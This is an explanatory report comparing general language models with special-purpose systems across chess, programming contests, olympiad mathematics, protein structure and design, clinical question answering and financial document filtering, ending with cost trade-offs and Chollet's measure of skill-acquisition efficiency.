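General language models have improved quickly at chess. When Liu and colleagues tested 13 of them in more than 800 games, none beat Maia-1100, the engine that imitates an amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. By November 2026, 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting ranked above Maia-1900, which imitates much stronger amateurs, on ChessBenchLLM.

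The order at the top is uncertain because the leading models have played few games. Eubos, the highest-rated engine on the site, has a fixed rating of 2357. Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score against Eubos is 0.14 per game if its true rating is at the bottom of its interval and 0.63 if it is at the top.

Eubos's record gives some reason to doubt the higher figure. Eubos won 63 of its 64 games on the site and drew the other. The Elo formula predicts that result against opponents rated about 1515, so the record fits the leading models' ratings only if Eubos played mostly weaker models. The site's developer also expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting an opponent's recurring weaknesses.

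### The distance to Stockfish

Eubos is itself far weaker than the best engines. CCRL (2026), which tests chess engines against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its list for fast games in May 2026. The margin of error was only 10 points either way because the list draws on nearly two million games.

The difference between 3792 and Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243 is not meaningful, because the two ratings come from different pools. Organizers set each pool's scale by assigning ratings to some players in advance, and they do this in different ways. Maia-1100 is rated 1628 on ChessBenchLLM but 2220 in Liu and colleagues' competition. Even CCRL has several scales, and in February 2026 Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

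A comparison within one pool avoids this problem. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each language model play 32 games, four against each of eight engines with ratings on the Lichess scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. Four of the opponents were versions of Stockfish that could examine only a small number of positions before each move:

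| Positions per move | Stockfish's rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1978 |
| 100 | 2085 |
| 1,000 | 2597 |
| 3,000 | 2838 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger than Stockfish when Stockfish examined 100 positions per move, but weaker when it examined 1,000. Stockfish would need about 14 millionths of a second to examine 1,000 positions at the speed it reached in its first match against AlphaZero.

Specialists also win without any search. Bhaskar and colleagues took a network from Leela Chess Zero to use in a chess model of their own. This network can choose a move from the current position alone, without examining any continuations, and its rating was 2987, as Novaknown reports in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). That is 786 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose expected score against the network is

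1 / (1 + 10^(786/400)) = 1 / (1 + 92.3) ≈ 0.011

or about one point in 93 games. The network has 240 million weights, far fewer than even the small chess-trained model had. So the specialist's advantage doesn't come only from calculating millions of positions. A network that trained only on chess also judges a position much better at first sight than a general model does after long reasoning.

This conclusion holds even though 32 games is a small sample. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report intervals, but the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use gives a margin of about ±175 points for a player rated 2201 against these eight engines. Even at the top of that range, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have an expected score of 0.03 against the search-free network.

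### Why the measurements disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating varies by more than 1,000 points between tests. The lowest figure comes from the ChessBench benchmark, as summarized in *ChessBench* (2026), a report the language model Claude wrote from the benchmark's public rankings.

| Test | Rating | What the model receives | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | 2201 | Current and earlier positions, with a request for a detailed analysis | Rule not stated |
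| ChessBenchLLM, November 2026 | 2178 | Position, diagram, moves so far and earlier reasoning | One retry, then a loss |
| LLM Chess, May 2026 | 1511 | Board and legal moves on request, no history | Loss after three invalid replies |
| ChessBench, July 2026 | 1149 | Not stated in the summary | Loss, according to the summary |

Another ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, gave the model 1874 in April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

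The ratings differ partly because the tests use different scales. The first two tests use ratings from Lichess, while LLM Chess uses Chess.com's, and the notes on the *LLM Chess* leaderboard warn against comparing ratings from different pools. But a change of scale would move all the models up or down together, and the gaps between models also vary from test to test. GPT-5.5 was 21 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on LLM Chess and 30 points below it on ChessBench. On ChessBenchLLM, with both models on medium reasoning, it was 1,573 points below.

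Even the close agreement between the first two rows is partly luck. At high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues but 1587 on ChessBenchLLM, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in the same series, was rated 1822 in the former and 735 on the latter.

The prompts may explain some of this difference. Bhaskar and colleagues asked for a detailed analysis of the position, several promising moves and a main line of play, while ChessBenchLLM's prompt requires a single move. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with Sol often cost more than $15. ChessBenchLLM's incomplete records show that a game cost at least $1.20, so Sol may have done much less reasoning on ChessBenchLLM.

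Illegal moves also matter, because small error rates add up over a game. On ChessBenchLLM, 99.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempts are legal, which implies an 11% chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves. For GPT-5.5 on low reasoning, 98% are legal, which implies a 55% chance. After each of these errors, one more mistake loses the game. A harness that supplies the legal moves removes most of this risk.

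The effect of forfeits on a model's rating depends on how strong its opponents are. Suppose a model forfeits 19% of its games. Against opponents of equal strength, this lowers its score from 50% to 40.5% and its rating by about 67 points. Against much weaker opponents, it can score at most 81%, even if it wins every other game, so its rating can't rise more than about 250 points above theirs.

ChessBench's figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeited at most 19% of its games. The benchmark multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move, and Gemini scored 0.81. Forfeits could explain much of its low rating if it played mainly weak opponents, but the summary has no information about its opponents.

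The summary attributes the weak play to a failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Choosing from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so something else, such as the answer format, probably caused the failures on the remaining 27% of moves. Versions of Claude Opus also made legal first attempts on 85% to 99% of moves on ChessBenchLLM, which provides no list. GPT-5.4 had the best legality score on ChessBench but a lower rating than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so legality alone does not determine strength.

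### Epoch's Chess Puzzles

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because the model chooses one move in each position, and no single error ends a game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that appear in no other source, so models can't have memorized the answers. Epoch had a weakened version of Stockfish play games from random openings, then used full-strength Stockfish to find positions in those games with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. Epoch removed most of the obvious answers, such as capturing an undefended piece.

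Each model receives the position in FEN, may write up to a million tokens, and gets credit only for the best move. When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%.

Five chess players also tried 20 puzzles each without an engine. Four reported US Chess Federation ratings, and Player E reported a Chess.com rating.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
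|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

These scores are rough because each is based on only 20 puzzles. AI models also scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on the players' puzzles than on the full set, so the players' puzzles were slightly harder. At launch, the best models were therefore probably no better at these puzzles than the weakest of the five players.

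In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues used a more lenient standard, counting a move as a mistake only if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake 89% of the time. At that rate, it would make about four mistakes in a 40-move game. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a mistake 82.5% of the time, and its whole predicted line was free of mistakes in 66.9% of the puzzles.

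### Kaggle Game Arena

In 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle launched Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where language models play against one another. In its first chess tournament that August, o3 beat Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, according to *Deep Research Report*, an apparently machine-written account. Each model had four attempts to produce a legal move, but Kimi K2 still lost all four of its games against o3 within eight moves because it could not find a legal move.

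By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on the platform. Google says their approach is closer to human pattern recognition than to an engine's calculation, and that their written reasoning discusses familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. The two models also led in Werewolf, a conversation game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them.

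Google added poker at the same time, with a tournament of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em for the eight leading language models. Student of Games beat the specialist program Slumbot at this form of poker. All the tournament's entrants were language models, so it could show which of them played best but not how far they were from a specialist. The platform's chess ratings have the same limitation.

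### Why a model from 2023 plays well

In November 2026, ChessBenchLLM rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and far above GPT-5.5, although it answers without a separate reasoning stage and costs about four cents per game. Its rating is based on 118 games, which makes it more reliable than most. Carlini, a casual player who tested the model soon after its release, reported that it could beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not complete a game against him without making illegal moves.

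Game records in the training data probably explain part of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's strength at chess. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players rated 1800 or higher. A model that learns to predict the next move in such games learns to imitate fairly strong players. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have learned from similar records.

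However, GPT-4 did learn from those games, and its ChessBenchLLM rating is only 6. The form of the task may explain the difference. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was built to continue text, which is close to predicting the next move in a game record. GPT-4 and the ordinary GPT-3.5-turbo, which is rated −500, answer questions in a conversation. Willison also describes experiments in which a model played much better after seeing just three examples of positions and valid moves. Having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped it keep track of the board. A model can therefore have learned a good deal about chess that it doesn't use when asked an ordinary question.

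### Chess strength and general ability

Language models' chess ratings partly follow their general progress. The ratings of Google's models rose from 345 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1963 for Gemini 3 Pro, 2178 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2243 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Kolasani and colleagues also found that models trained to reason did far better at chess than those that were not, as they do in many other fields.

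OpenAI's models improved much less steadily. On high reasoning, the ratings were 1430 for GPT-5.1, 1072 for GPT-5.2, 1148 for GPT-5.4, 378 for GPT-5.5, 1587 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1996 for GPT-6 Astra. Chess ratings are a poor measure of general ability, since GPT-5.5 was rated below a text-completion model from 2023 and about the same as a program that moves at random, which has a rating of 400 on the site. Epoch AI thinks chess has little broader significance, though it finds its puzzles useful as an inexpensive test of planning and spatial reasoning.

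The amount of reasoning can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3 Flash was rated 328 with minimal reasoning and 1866 with medium reasoning. But more reasoning does not always help. Gemini 3 Flash was rated 1755 on the high setting, and GPT-5.5 played no better on high than on low.

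## Benchmarks in mathematics, programming, biology, medicine and finance

Chess engines still have a large lead over general models, but in programming contests and olympiad mathematics, general models overtook the best special-purpose systems of 2024 within about a year. General models remain far behind special-purpose systems at predicting protein shapes. In medicine and finance, most special-purpose systems are themselves language models with extra training or a restricted set of sources, which makes it harder to tell what specialization contributed.

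### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems worth 600 points in total, and about 360 points earned a gold medal. Each problem consisted of several subtasks with their own points. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counted.

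*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI models on contest problems. o1 is a general model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI turned it into a contest specialist, o1-ioi, by adding reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing what to submit. o3 is a later general model that competed without this procedure.

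The procedure for o1-ioi had four steps:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system scored each group, using a learned estimate of quality and the programs' results on the contest's public examples and the model's own tests.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks, until it had solved them or used up its 50 submissions.

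Writing so many programs helps because even a rare success becomes likely after enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one attempt in a thousand produces a correct program, 50 attempts will include a correct one only 5% of the time, but 10,000 attempts almost always will. The difficulty is then finding a correct one among thousands of wrong ones.

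o1-ioi took part in the 2024 contest under the same rules as the students and scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added 57. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362 points, just enough for gold. It had written enough correct programs for a gold medal but often failed to pick them out.

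OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, and it scored 396 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow, simple program that was easy to get right and comparing its answers with those of its faster program on small inputs.

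In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training in programming raised this to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. About three quarters of the specialist's gain over o1 therefore came from choosing among programs, and the rest came from the extra training.

| Base model | General version | Contest specialist |
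|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 | Not reported |

o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialized for programming contests, scored 541 points higher than o1. o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi, but that gap doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, because o3 was a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning. A contest specialist built on o3 might have beaten o3. OpenAI's result shows that a general model can overtake an older specialist, but it doesn't show how much specialization would still add.

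OpenAI tested its own models, but this matters less in competitive programming than in most fields because a contest's hidden tests determine whether a program works. The 2024 olympiad also took place after o3's training data cutoff, and OpenAI searched the data for the problems and did not find them.

o3 also did better than o1 outside contests. It scored 22.8 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software, without any special selection procedure. The procedure for o1-ioi would be hard to reuse there, since it relies on subtasks and public examples that ordinary software projects don't provide.

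Teams with weaker base models still benefit from hand-designed procedures. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Like OpenAI, they generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes specializing the model itself with artificial training problems, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, followed by repeated correction of its answers.

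### Olympiad and research mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two special-purpose systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems.

AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its network proposed proof steps instead of chess moves, a search explored the promising ones, and Lean checked whether the proof was complete. AlphaProof trained on tens of millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to draw on a diagram, and another program worked out everything that followed from the known facts about the diagram.

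AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while the students had nine hours in all.

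A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 problems, the minimum for gold. Both were general models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

The problems change every year, so the seven-point rise is only a rough measure of progress. But the general models also did not need the human translators or the extra days, so their advantage is larger than the scores show. Google did give its model some special preparation, including access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general advice about olympiad problems in its instructions. Lean guarantees that AlphaProof's proofs are correct, whereas an expert has to read an ordinary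 proof to check it. The scores do not reflect this advantage.

By late 2026, general models were solving much harder problems. Epoch AI, the research group behind the chess puzzles, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose Tier 4 contains research-level problems. On the revised version of Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, according to a table that the software company Vellum took from OpenAI's announcement. These percentages match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 first appeared in July 2025.

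OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, though Epoch withholds some. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large number, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can write a complete proof. The table includes only general models, so it does not show how a current system specialized in theorem proving would compare.

### AlphaFold and protein structure

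A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold became the standard example of a successful special-purpose system because it predicted protein shapes with high accuracy in a blind test.

CASP, a test of protein-structure prediction, takes place every two years. Its organizers send each team the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, so the teams cannot look up the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's main chain with a median error of about 1 ångström, or one ten-millionth of a millimetre. The next best team's error was almost three times as large.

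AlphaFold 2's design depends on facts about proteins and includes two features that a general language model doesn't have built in. First, it compares a sequence with those of related proteins from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together as proteins evolve probably touch each other in the folded shape. Second, it keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates these entries in groups of three. This helps keep the distances between amino acids consistent, since one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two combined.

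AlphaFold's success is also narrow. *ProCyon* (Queen, Calef and Zitnik, 2024) counts it among the breakthroughs in biology but describes predicting a protein's role in the body as an open challenge.

OpenAI made a direct comparison on structure prediction in November 2026. It used the TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

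L is the number of amino acids, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of amino acid i after the two shapes are aligned as closely as possible. The reference distance d₀ depends on the protein's length and is about 4 ångströms for a chain of 115 amino acids. In a chain of that length, an amino acid in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, one that is 4 ångströms off adds about 0.5, and one that is 8 ångströms off adds about 0.2. A score above 0.5 usually means the prediction has the right overall fold.

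*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model had an average TM-score of 0.38, compared with 0.93 for the specialist ESMFold2. This is the clearest win for a specialist outside chess, and it is credible because OpenAI had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

### Designing proteins with GPT-6

The structure test was part of a larger project described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The project focused mainly on the reverse problem, designing a new protein with a desired shape or function. The models could reason and write code but could not use specialist biology models to generate their designs.

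In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Specialists still did much of the work:

1. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shape of each minibinder.
2. SolubleMPNN, a specialist model, chose an amino-acid sequence that should fold into that shape.
3. Two more specialists, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened the candidates.
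4. The protein company Onava made 322 of the remaining designs and tested whether they attached to their targets.

Thirty-five of the 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Each of the five targets had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A.

RFdiffusion, a specialist system, had a 19% hit rate across five targets in its original 2023 paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from OpenAI's figure, because that figure's margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. However, the two studies shared only some targets, and OpenAI notes that the hit rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers screen the designs and what they count as binding.

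Stricter screening can raise the share of tested designs that bind without any improvement in the model that produced them. Suppose 5% of a model's raw designs would bind. If screening keeps 80% of these and 20% of the rest, 17% of the designs that reach the laboratory will bind. If stricter screening keeps 60% of the good designs and 5% of the rest, 39% will bind. To compare GPT-6.2 with RFdiffusion fairly, researchers would have to put shapes from both through the same sequence model, screening and laboratory test.

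In another experiment, GPT-6.2 started from known structures and chose the sequences itself. Faisal reports that 85% of its designs for the target MDM2 and 62% of those for VEGF-A bound. The median design differed from the original binder at 43% of positions for MDM2 and 50% for VEGF-A, so the sequences were not close copies. Of the redesigned antibody fragments, 128 of 182 bound to one target and 179 of 272 bound to another. These rates are much higher than those for the minibinders, probably because the models began with shapes that were already known to work.

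OpenAI also tested its models on computer benchmarks. The next table combines figures from Faisal and from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI's score | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment (MotifBench) | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
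| Fit a small molecule to a protein (PoseBusters) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a complete structure from its sequence | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The result in the first row is less impressive for anyone who wants to use the technology now, because the 43.7% comes from an internal research model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same benchmark.

The lead on PoseBusters is large partly because of the system chosen for comparison. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 scored about 76% on a version of that test in 2024, and it had to predict the protein's shape as well. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorized some answers, because the structures in several benchmarks were already public. Memorization could have inflated the docking score, and the poor result on structure prediction is more striking given this possible advantage.

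Results for predicting the effects of mutations are harder to compare. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports a record of 0.556 for the specialist VenusREM2 on ProteinGym, a broad benchmark of mutation effects. ProteinGym covers several protein functions besides stability, so the similar scores don't show that the models are equally good.

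GPT-6.2 is more flexible than special-purpose systems. A researcher can tell it in plain language where a protein should attach, or how many coils and strands the protein should have. A special-purpose system usually needs new code or further training before it can follow a new kind of instruction.

### Clinical tools and medical models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are specialized tools that answer doctors' questions using only clinical sources. Both write their answers in ordinary language, so they also depend on language models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared them with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items, and the general models did better.

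In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study that tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, this version used 500 questions from two benchmarks, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. The general models again outperformed the clinical tools.

The MedQA benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient, and the correct answer is the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The other benchmark, HealthBench, contains realistic conversations about health, and graders compare each answer with criteria that doctors wrote.

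The companies behind both clinical tools criticized the study. OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. It has a large commercial stake in the matter, since investors have valued it at $17 billion, according to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*.

Both benchmarks in the study were public before the models in its later version came out, so the general models may have seen some of the questions or answers in training. OpenAI created HealthBench, which could favour GPT-5.2, though that would not explain the scores of Gemini and Claude. AI graders may also prefer the long, thorough answers that general models tend to write. Doctors may choose a clinical tool because it cites current guidelines, which exam questions do not test. The study is good evidence that the clinical tools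 are no better than general models at answering standard medical questions, but weaker evidence of how useful they are in a clinic.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, except MedGemma-27B, which often came second. But the general models were often larger or more recent, and the paper cautions against concluding from these results that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

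Google built MedGemma by giving its general model Gemma 3 medical training, so comparing the two at the same size is a fairer test of that training. In Google's published results, MedGemma with four billion weights scored 64.4% on MedQA, compared with 50.7% for Gemma 3 at that size, so the medical training clearly helped. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma lost only a little of its general ability. On medical images, MedGemma beat much larger general models.

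Special-purpose models have a bigger advantage when the right answer depends on an organization's own rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested models on sorting patients' requests into one hospital's categories. A model with 0.1 billion weights, trained on the hospital's own data, did better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about 70 times its size, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model. The larger models were given no examples, and their medical knowledge was of little use for working out which requests the hospital counts as, for example, a prescription refill.

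### From BloombergGPT to Bridgewater

In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Slightly more than half of the training data was financial text, such as news and company filings, and the rest was general. Training took about 53 days on 512 graphics processors. BloombergGPT beat general models of similar size on financial tasks and did about as well as they did on ordinary ones.

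BloombergGPT's lead did not last. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Bloomberg announced its model. On ConvFinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 scored 76%, while BloombergGPT had scored 43%. The result showed that a company could spend a great deal on a specialized model and find that a general one was already better. It did not show that financial training was worthless, because GPT-4 was probably a much larger model.

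The hedge fund Bridgewater tried a different approach in 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. The lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from Bridgewater investors' daily work. One was to decide whether an article was relevant to a senior investment professional. Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested* mentions two others: deciding whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates and finding where the boilerplate begins in a research report.

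The leading general models scored below 50% when they received only a short description of the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reworded some of the questions, which raised the score of the best general model, GPT-5.5, to 78.2%. Software that automatically improves prompts did not raise it further. Bridgewater wanted at least 80%, the minimum it thought its investors would trust.

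Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open general model, on labels from expert investors. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that the fine-tuned model reached an average accuracy of 84.7%. The error rate fell by about 30%, from 21.8% to 15.3%. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment*, the model cost 13.8 times less to run than the general models.

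Detailed instructions added at least 28 percentage points, while fine-tuning added 6.5 over the best general model with those instructions. The specialist's lead would have been more than 34 points if the companies had compared it with general models that had only the short description.

Bridgewater's model and BloombergGPT also learned from different kinds of data. BloombergGPT learned mostly from large amounts of financial text, and much of what it learned was available to general models too. Bridgewater's labels recorded its investors' own judgments, which general models could not have learned from public text. Bridgewater also fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3-235B, so it didn't have to pay to train general language and reasoning abilities from scratch.

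The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the results come from the companies' own tests. Thinking Machines Lab also sells a fine-tuning service. The companies say that many other internal tasks show the same pattern, but outsiders can't check this. The comparison ended in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Why specialization is hard to isolate

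A newer or stronger base model can hide the effect of specialization, as with o3 and o1-ioi. But Bridgewater's specialist beat GPT-5.5 even though its own base model, Qwen3-235B, came out about a year earlier, in 2025, and was weaker on most general benchmarks. The same fine-tuning might have produced a larger lead if applied to GPT-5.5.

Differences in computing power create a similar problem, both during training and when a model answers. AlphaProof spent days on a single problem, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for one subtask. A system that uses ten times as much computation as its rival may win for that reason alone. It is fairest to compare scores at several amounts of computation, because one system may be better with a small amount and the other with a large one.

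Test questions in the training data can also distort a comparison. If a model has memorized a share m of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, its measured accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × a

A model that would get 80% of new questions right scores 85% if it has memorized the answers to a quarter of the test. Memorization is more likely to help general models, whose training data covers much of the public internet, although a specialist built on a general model has the same advantage. Private tests such as Bridgewater's avoid this problem, as do tests newer than the models and benchmarks such as *LiveProteinBench* (2025), which was designed to exclude anything the models might have seen.

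Private tests have their own weakness, because only their owners can run them. A company that tests its own product chooses the tasks, the rival models, their instructions and which results to publish. These choices can make the product look better than it is, even without dishonesty. If the company tries 20 tasks on which its system and a rival are equally good, its system will probably score higher on about ten by chance, and a report on only the best six would make it look clearly superior. Results are more convincing when an outside body sets the test, as in CASP, or grades the answers, as the olympiad's coordinators did for Google in 2025.

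Many of these specialists began as general models. OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1, Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, and Bridgewater's model started as Qwen3-235B. A win by such a specialist shows that extra training on one task is useful, but it is also evidence for broad training, since the specialist relies on abilities it acquired before specializing. AlphaFold 2 is a stronger case for building a specialist from the start, because its designers built the network around proteins rather than adapting a general model.

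### How cost changes the result

Accuracy alone would make a small specialist and a large general model equals if both scored 85%. For someone who uses them millions of times, the specialist may be much better. The decision depends on the cost of building the specialist (F), the general model's cost per task (g) and the specialist's cost per task (s). The specialist becomes cheaper after

F / (g − s)

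tasks. Suppose a general model costs 5 cents per document and a fine-tuned one costs 13.8 times less, or about 0.36 cents. If expert labels and training cost $100,000, the specialist pays for itself after about 2.2 million documents.

| Documents | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $100,400 |
| 1 million | $50,000 | $103,600 |
| 10 million | $500,000 | $136,200 |

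These figures are invented, except for the factor of 13.8, but they show why a hedge fund that reads documents all day might want a specialist and a small firm might not. Bridgewater's specialist also made 6.5 fewer errors per 100 documents than GPT-5.5. If each error wastes a dollar of an employee's time, avoiding these errors saves another 6.5 cents per document, and the specialist in the example pays for itself after about 900,000 documents.

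The savings can be much larger with smaller models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that the most expensive model in its comparison cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. The smallest MedGemma could also run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records would not have to leave the building.

Scale matters most in biology. In May 2026, the research institute Biohub released a protein atlas with 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Predicting that many structures with a general model would cost $11 million even at one cent per protein, so it would be a poor choice even if its predictions were as good as a specialized model's.

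By this calculation, general models cost less when the work keeps changing. If Bridgewater's investors want to filter documents by a new criterion, they can give a general model new instructions the same day. A specialist may need new labels and further training, which adds to F each time. A firm with 50 tasks and 1,000 documents for each would pay $2,500 to use the general model in the example, while building 50 specialists at $100,000 each would cost $5 million.

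## Tests of adaptation to games and puzzles not seen before

A general model is cheaper for work that keeps changing only if it can do the new tasks, and high scores on old tasks are weak evidence that it can. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. They can write their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's team did, or train it on enough data, as AlphaZero's team did with millions of games of self-play. Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

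### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet's definition uses three main quantities. Priors are the part of the solution that a learner has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the training situations don't reveal, so it is high when the test differs greatly from the training. All three are relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task at a chosen level. For a single task, the core of the definition is

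efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

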